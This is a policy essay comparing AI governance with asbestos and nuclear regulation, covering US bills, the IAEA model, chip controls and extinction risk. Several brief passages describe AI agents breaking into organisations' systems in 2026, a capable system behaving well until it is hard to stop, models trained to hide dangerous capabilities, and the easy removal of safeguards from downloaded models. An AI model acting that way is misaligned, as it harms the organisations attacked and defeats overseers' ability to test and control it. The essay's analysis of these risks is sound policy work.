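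Congress has plenty of proposals but has not passed a frontier safety law. In September, Stanciuc (2026) counted three AI bills, none with a timetable for a vote (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). One, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The more modest FRONTIER Act, which a Republican introduced in June, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk".

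The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Public pressure would therefore have to move Republicans or Trump, just as the test ban needed senators from both parties.

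State laws may also lead to federal rules. American chemical manufacturers accepted a stronger federal law in 2016 partly because they wanted one national standard instead of many state ones. AI developers have the same motive, and they may face more state laws now that the elections have given Democrats full control of six more states. Legislators disagree about the terms, and a new draft of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, which would leave developers without the single standard they want.

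### Which conditions AI now meets

| Condition | In December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Partly | Agents broke into companies' systems, and some families blame chatbots for suicides, but catastrophic loss of control has no victims yet |
| Focusing event | Yes | The July intrusion was sudden and showed that worse could happen |
| Independent measurement | Partly | Outside experts can test models, but they need developers' cooperation to see internal ones |
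| Organised group | Yes | Campaigns exist in many countries, though most are new and small |
| Safer option | Partly | Developers can test more and delay releases, at the risk of losing ground to rivals |
| Official body able to act | Partly | The European Commission has powers over frontier models that no US federal agency has |
| Industry interest | Partly | Several companies ask for regulation, on terms they help to write |

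AI in the United States most resembles the nuclear industry just after Three Mile Island, except that it has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This difference is important because the NRC could respond to alarm with new requirements within months, without a vote in a divided Congress.

The AI industry's motives for supporting regulation are unclear. In June, OpenAI published a plan for federal oversight by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for binding rules like those for aircraft and drugs. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik doubts their motives. He notes that many AI companies belong to a consortium run by the center's parent agency, and he thinks the center could end up serving the industry.

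Asbestos companies' cooperation let Britain adopt dust rules quickly in 1931, but the companies also helped make the standard lenient. Support from AI developers therefore makes a federal law more likely but doesn't ensure that it will be strict. Incident reports and outside audits look like the easiest requirements to start with, since the FRONTIER Act includes both and developers have already accepted auditors in principle. A pause looks much less likely, because it lacks a way to verify compliance and would cost developers far more.

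### Should governments wait for a disaster?

Hiltzik writes that regulation almost always comes well after the harm. Congress created a regulator for the stock market five years after the crash of 1929. Doctors identified black lung disease among coal miners in the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust didn't begin until 1969. These precedents give people reason to expect that Congress will wait for a disaster before regulating AI.

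But governments can make rules before a disaster. The United States began licensing reactors before any American reactor accident had harmed the public, and the European Union and California passed their AI laws without an AI catastrophe. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that product liability and other existing laws already apply to AI companies. Governments could enforce those laws now.

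Whether waiting to regulate is tolerable depends on the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. His case is reasonable for harm from ordinary use. Societies accept car accidents and learn from them, and a ban could also do harm, as when people burn coal because regulators have blocked a reactor. Legislators who act before they have evidence may also regulate the wrong thing. California's 2024 bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Analysts expected the cost of that much computation to fall to about $31 million by 2029, so dangerous models could have fallen outside the law by then.

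For loss of control, the argument for learning from accidents is weaker because the first serious accident might be the last. Suppose that limited accidents are ten times as common as catastrophes and that they happen at random. The chance that a catastrophe comes first is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If governments act only after the third limited accident, the chance that a catastrophe comes before they act is

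1 − (10/11)³ ≈ 0.25, or 25 per cent.

Nobody knows the ratio of early warnings to disasters, but the calculation still shows why ignoring warnings is dangerous even when they greatly outnumber disasters. The intrusions of 2026 were such warnings, and Congress has not yet passed a law in response.

Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette. People who think catastrophe is far less likely will tolerate more delay in regulating AI. But they too need to explain how a government would recover if they were wrong, since it could not undo a catastrophe the way it could repeal an unnecessary audit requirement.

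### Hasty and symbolic rules

Pressure can also produce bad rules. In April 1838 the boilers of the American steamboat *Moselle* exploded, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed an inspection law that year, but the law set no standard for a safe boiler and required only "suitable" lifeboats. Inspectors in different ports applied different standards, and boats kept exploding.

In 1852 Congress passed a second steamboat safety law, 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people. It required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Both laws followed disasters quickly, so speed alone does not explain why the first was so vague. The second was more precise, but local officials still carried out the inspections. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and running on a badly repaired boiler, blew up and killed more than 1,700 people.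 Congress created a central inspection service six years later.

AI legislation could repeat both mistakes. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Ekō's petition *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) makes the same demand and points out that nuclear plants have shutdown protocols. But the reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically, and its core still melted. Likewise, an AI company's off switch would not stop a stolen copy of the model or one running elsewhere. Developers should have the switch, but requiring only that would leave much of the danger in place.

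Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. His argument is weakened by the fact that Congress doesn't usually use such time well. EPA spent ten years on its first asbestos ban and still left out calculations that the judges who reviewed it considered essential. During a pause, developers would also have a strong incentive to lobby to end it, and public attention might fade before the permanent rules were ready.

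A law passed quickly could instead set a date by which Congress must revise it. Merewether found gaps in Britain's 1931 rules within a year, but the Home Office did not act on his warning, and the dust rules stayed in force until 1969. If an AI law expired after two or three years, its supporters would have to return to Congress with evidence of its gaps. They could also lose the vote, which is the main argument against an expiry date while Congress is so divided.

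## Where AI resembles asbestos and nuclear technology, and where it does not

Legislators who copy a rule from asbestos or nuclear power regulation assume that AI resembles those hazards in whatever way made the rule work. People who make these comparisons are often vague about which resemblance they mean. For example, two well-known writers have likened AI to asbestos but mean quite different things by it.

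### Two versions of the asbestos comparison

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, compared machine learning to asbestos at a Harvard Medical School conference in 2019, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019). Machine learning systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Zittrain said that machine learning was "all over the place" although nobody had explicitly installed it, and that people might regret its hidden effects when it was "too hard to get it all out".

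A hospital could end up using AI without ever deciding to adopt it. It might buy a scanner, a booking system and a records program, each with a trained model inside. If one of the models made subtle mistakes, the staff might not know it was there.

According to the Berkman Klein Center, which Zittrain directed, he said that AI in health care could turn out like asbestos if people did it badly. He did not think this was inevitable. He pointed out that image software is easy to fool. After MIT students changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, Google's software identified it as guacamole with complete certainty.

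Zittrain calls the habit of relying on answers that nobody can explain "intellectual debt". Aspirin dates from the late nineteenth century, but scientists could not explain how it worked until the late twentieth. Machine learning adds to this debt quickly, because a model can give good answers without anyone knowing why.

In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, an essay for *The Guardian*, the novelist and technology journalist Cory Doctorow calls AI "the asbestos in the walls of our technological society" and blames financiers and technology monopolies for putting it there. As Wilkins reports in *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*, Doctorow argues that AI companies need investors to believe that AI can replace workers, so they persuade employers to dismiss people in favour of systems that cannot do the work. When the investment runs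 out, the companies will shut down the models. By then the workers will have retrained, retired or given up looking for work, and nobody will be left to do the job.

| | Asbestos | Zittrain's version of AI | Doctorow's version of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Yes | Often, though nobody can fully explain how | Not well enough to replace a worker |
| Why do people install it? | It is cheap and effective | It comes inside other products | Investors want growth and employers want lower wages |
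| How does it do harm? | Its dust causes disease decades later | Its hidden faults come to light later | Skilled workers leave and nobody replaces them |
| What is left at the end? | Fibres in millions of buildings | Systems that are too hard to remove | Unfilled jobs, after the models have gone |

Zittrain worries that AI will be impossible to get rid of, whereas Doctorow expects most of it to disappear and leave damage behind.

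### How well does asbestos fit?

Zittrain's version is closer to the history. Asbestos spread because it worked so well, and that left far more of it to remove.

Doctorow's version depends on AI being bad at the work. He claimed that AI experiments were failing at 95 per cent of the companies that tried them, but projects may fail because of poor planning as much as poor models, and the models have changed since. In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, which is skilled work, though it does not show that they can replace a nurse or an accountant. An employer can also dismiss someone before AI is able to do their job. In a podcast with Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), Doctorow argued that the investment bubble and the new working arrangements matter more than what the technology can do. But if the systems do the job and stay affordable, replacing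 workers with them will not leave work undone.

Both versions are weaker because asbestos does not change, whereas a developer can alter an AI model overnight. A fibre installed in 1960 is as dangerous today as it was then, and it causes the same few diseases, so doctors know what to look for. Some faults in AI are much easier to fix, since one update can correct them in every hospital that uses the model, while contractors have to remove asbestos building by building. But an update can also introduce a fault everywhere at once, and frequent changes keep making evidence of harm out of date, as cleaner factories did in the latency lacuna.

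A company can withdraw a model in minutes if the model runs only on the company's own computers. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, very little can stop people from using and copying it, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*.

Even a model that the supplier can switch off may be hard to give up. If a hospital has relied on software to read scans for ten years, it may have no staff who can read them unaided. The loss of skills that concerns Doctorow would then make AI as hard to remove as Zittrain fears. Hospitals that start early can prevent this fairly cheaply by listing the products that contain trained models and having staff regularly practise without them. A similar list for asbestos would have helped the owners of old buildings.

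Many of AI's harms, such as those of a cyberattack, appear at once. Asbestos, whose harms take decades to appear, is a poor guide to them and is of almost no use for understanding loss of control. The comparison fits best where AI does slow damage in ordinary use and people have come to depend on it.

### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

The nuclear comparison has produced much more academic work. Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language writing on AI governance that drew explicitly on nuclear history, then following up references. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without properly studying a nuclear case or that made no recommendations. The review therefore probably omits scholars who studied nuclear history and concluded that it had no lessons for AI. It is a good guide to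 how people use the comparison, but it cannot show how often the comparison is valid.

The works deal with four problems:

- how societies first respond to a powerful new technology
- how rival states manage the danger to their security
- which international agencies and treaties could help
- how one country can regulate safety within its borders.

Much of the argument about early responses concerns secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. Katja Grace, who studied his efforts, found that he had limited success at best. The philosopher Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies who got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs. He concludes that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful AI system, because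 rivals would probably have the key ideas by then and the leader would have little time to spare.

Scholars of international security mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is not a weapon, but they borrow other ideas. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state holds back from a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races and patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

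Works on domestic regulation, including the proposals for licensing and liability modelled on nuclear power, are the most optimistic. Works on international agencies are much more divided.

Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology has uses besides supplying a template. The comparison provides terms such as "deterrence" and "verification", and warnings from policies that failed. It also makes bold proposals respectable, since leading statesmen seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. She argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar.

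She is right that a warning or a vocabulary requires less similarity than a template does, but a warning still applies only if AI shares the cause of the earlier failure. A vocabulary can also mislead. Anyone who talks about the "proliferation" of AI has already assumed that its spread is the main danger, when loss of control could begin inside a single company.

### The case against the comparison

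Critics mostly object to using nuclear governance as a template for AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) start with the materials. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both leave such distinctive traces that inspectors can detect tiny amounts. AI, by contrast, is software with thousands of uses, and its developers increasingly design it for everyone.

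Advanced computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that control over these chips can be evaded and is temporary. Smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

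Other scholars think chips are still worth controlling. Mauricio Baker studied how states checked compliance with nuclear treaties. In a work included in Hatz's review, he argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but they concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that a published model can spread without any new chips for training, which has no equivalent for uranium. Controls on chips could therefore slow the training of new models but would not recall a model that had already been published.

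AI Frontiers adds that even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas a slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful. Keeping a rival a year behind in AI therefore achieves much less than keeping a country from its first bomb. The essay allows for one exception, a superintelligent system that gave its creator a lasting lead, but calls the idea unproven. Many of the people who want an international agency are worried about such a system.

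The same essay plays down the fear that AI will help people build weapons of mass destruction. It points out that training more physicists also makes such weapons easier to build, yet nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, while anyone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model can run thousands of copies of it. Klyman and Piliero describe removing those safeguards as easy and inexpensive.

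Private companies also dominate AI. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. States built the first nuclear weapons, which made control more straightforward, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. This difference matters more for treaties, which bind governments, than for domestic safety rules. Governments can regulate private companies at home, as the United States does by licensing power reactors, which companies have owned since the 1950s. A treaty can also reach companies indirectly. Under the Outer Space Treaty, governments are responsible for what their countries' businesses do in space.

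*Homeland Security Newswire* argues that because nuclear accidents happened despite regulation and international cooperation, neither would do much for AI safety. That doesn't follow, because knowing what the rules achieved requires estimating how many accidents there would have been without them.

### Who decides which uses are safe?

Klyman and Piliero see a clear line between peaceful and military nuclear technology. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so other governments can supply the fuel on condition that it does neither. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists discover drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

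The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the nuclear half of this contrast in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where civilian use ended and military use began. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so governments had to negotiate over which plants to allow and how to monitor them. They adopted the controls they could agree on, even where better ones existed.

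Her reply weakens the claim that AI is ungovernable because its good and bad uses overlap. Negotiators could also set limits for AI, for example by restricting a few dangerous capabilities. But these limits would be harder to check than limits on uranium enrichment, which inspectors can verify by measuring a sample. AI negotiators would also have to agree on a test for a dangerous capability and on how to make sure that nobody had trained the model to hide it.

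### An atomic energy agency for AI

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the UN secretary-general António Guterres have all pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI. The IAEA came from the second American plan for international control of nuclear technology, which was far less ambitious than the first.

In March 1946 the US government published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written largely by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the development of the first atomic bombs. It proposed that an international organisation control the world's nuclear raw materials and be the only body allowed to carry out dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations later that year, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

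Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame its failure on the growing Cold War, both sides' reluctance to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy, and American domestic politics. In the same year, Vermeer notes, Congress banned sharing information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Vermeer thinks a national monopoly on the most advanced AI could be just as unrealistic.

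President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and it opened in 1957 with a much smaller task than he had proposed. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civil plants in countries without nuclear weapons to check that nobody diverts material for bombs. Röhrlich points out that Eisenhower also wanted to draw attention away from the military uses of the atom and to secure American leadership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

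Afina and Lewis oppose copying the IAEA for AI, but they call its inspections extraordinarily successful, though they missed Iraq's weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency found violations in North Korea but could not reverse them. Vermeer is more reserved, and thinks Eisenhower's initiative probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons by sharing technology, though it also led to many of today's controls. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, far fewer than officials feared in the 1960s, and one of them, South Africa, has since given them up.

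The IAEA was set up to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so it mainly inspects countries that do not have them. Supporters of an IAEA for AI seldom discuss this. An exact copy would inspect countries without frontier developers and largely leave alone the companies in the United States and China that build the most powerful models. It might reduce misuse by slowing the spread of those models, but it would do little about loss of control at the companies that already have them. An agency that could address that risk would need powers over the leading countries. This would be much closer to the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

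A similar refusal looks likely now. According to Homeland Security Newswire, China has interpreted recent American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in a technological lead. But the United States alone had the bomb in 1946, whereas both countries now have advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero report that the two control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. An agreement that restricted both equally would be easier to defend as fair than the Baruch Plan was, provided each could verify the other's compliance. The Baruch Plan was also a single negotiation, so its failure is weak evidence of what governments will accept eighty years later.

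Another difficulty is that nuclear governance developed slowly. The IAEA was founded 12 years after the first atomic bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the bomb. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same delays would produce an AI agency in 2034 and a treaty in force in 2047. Governments could move faster, but the nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect that they will.

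Vermeer thinks an IAEA for AI could work, but only if dangerous AI requires large resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, and governments agree that the risks are serious. The agency would also have to assure other countries of AI's benefits, so that they had less reason to build their own systems. If people can eventually train dangerous models on ordinary computers, he expects controls on equipment to fail.

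Most critics of the IAEA model propose alternatives. Afina and Lewis would have AI products released in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and would set up an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. Klyman and Piliero would restrict what governments do with AI rather than what they possess. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies had to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest similar warnings about AI accidents or the start of large training runs. Such warnings would be much easier to agree on than inspections. Compliance would be harder to check than it is at sea, though, because a navy can see a ship that fails to give warning, while a training run can't easily be seen from outside the data centre.

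### When nobody is left to learn

Exposure limits for asbestos and radiation came from studying people who had been hurt, and reactor operators got better training after the accident at Three Mile Island. In each case, people traced the harm to its cause and changed the rules for those who came later.

Safety officials have often set a limit, discovered that it was too lenient and lowered it, as they did repeatedly for radiation. They cannot find a tolerable risk of extinction that way, because if an AI system escaped control and wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to investigate the cause or correct the rule.

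Nuclear war is a partial counterexample, since governments worked to prevent it even though it had not happened. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear controls as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that policymakers will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because several leaders thought the spread could not be stopped. But the bombings did show what one weapon could do to a city, and planners could estimate what thousands would do. When Vermeer wrote in 2024, descriptions of an AI catastrophe were far less detailed.

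It is also hard to tell how well efforts to prevent nuclear war have worked. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the risk had been 3.6 per cent every year, the chance of getting through all 81 would be 0.964^81, or about 1 in 20. A yearly risk much higher than that is therefore unlikely, but the record is compatible with a yearly risk of 1 or 2 per cent, which few people would accept for nuclear war.

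The 2026 intrusions by AI agents are the closest thing to a Hiroshima for loss of control of AI, though nobody died. Developers can study them and fix the weaknesses they exposed. But the lessons may not apply to a far more capable system, which could find weaknesses nobody had noticed and might behave well until it was hard to stop. Physicists did not have this problem when they went from one bomb to a thousand, because the physics stayed the same.

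Some writers doubt that AI could cause extinction. Doctorow, whom Wilkins quotes, ridicules the idea that AI will become superintelligent and turn on people, and expects rich investors to make people poorer instead. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI. They accepted that relying too heavily on AI in vital services such as power grids could be dangerous, but not that it threatened human survival. If they are right, people will survive AI's failures and can learn from them, as they did from asbestos. The main lesson of asbestos would then be to learn faster. Afina and Lewis also warn that fear of extinction distracts from existing harm, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries, and that controls adopted too quickly can do harm themselves.

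The disagreement is about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, as many as workplace exposure to asbestos would cause worldwide in 400 years at the present rate. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, fewer than asbestos kills in Britain in two years. Sceptics can fairly object that multiplying a made-up probability by 8 billion will justify almost anything, but they too would need evidence to show that the lower probability is right.
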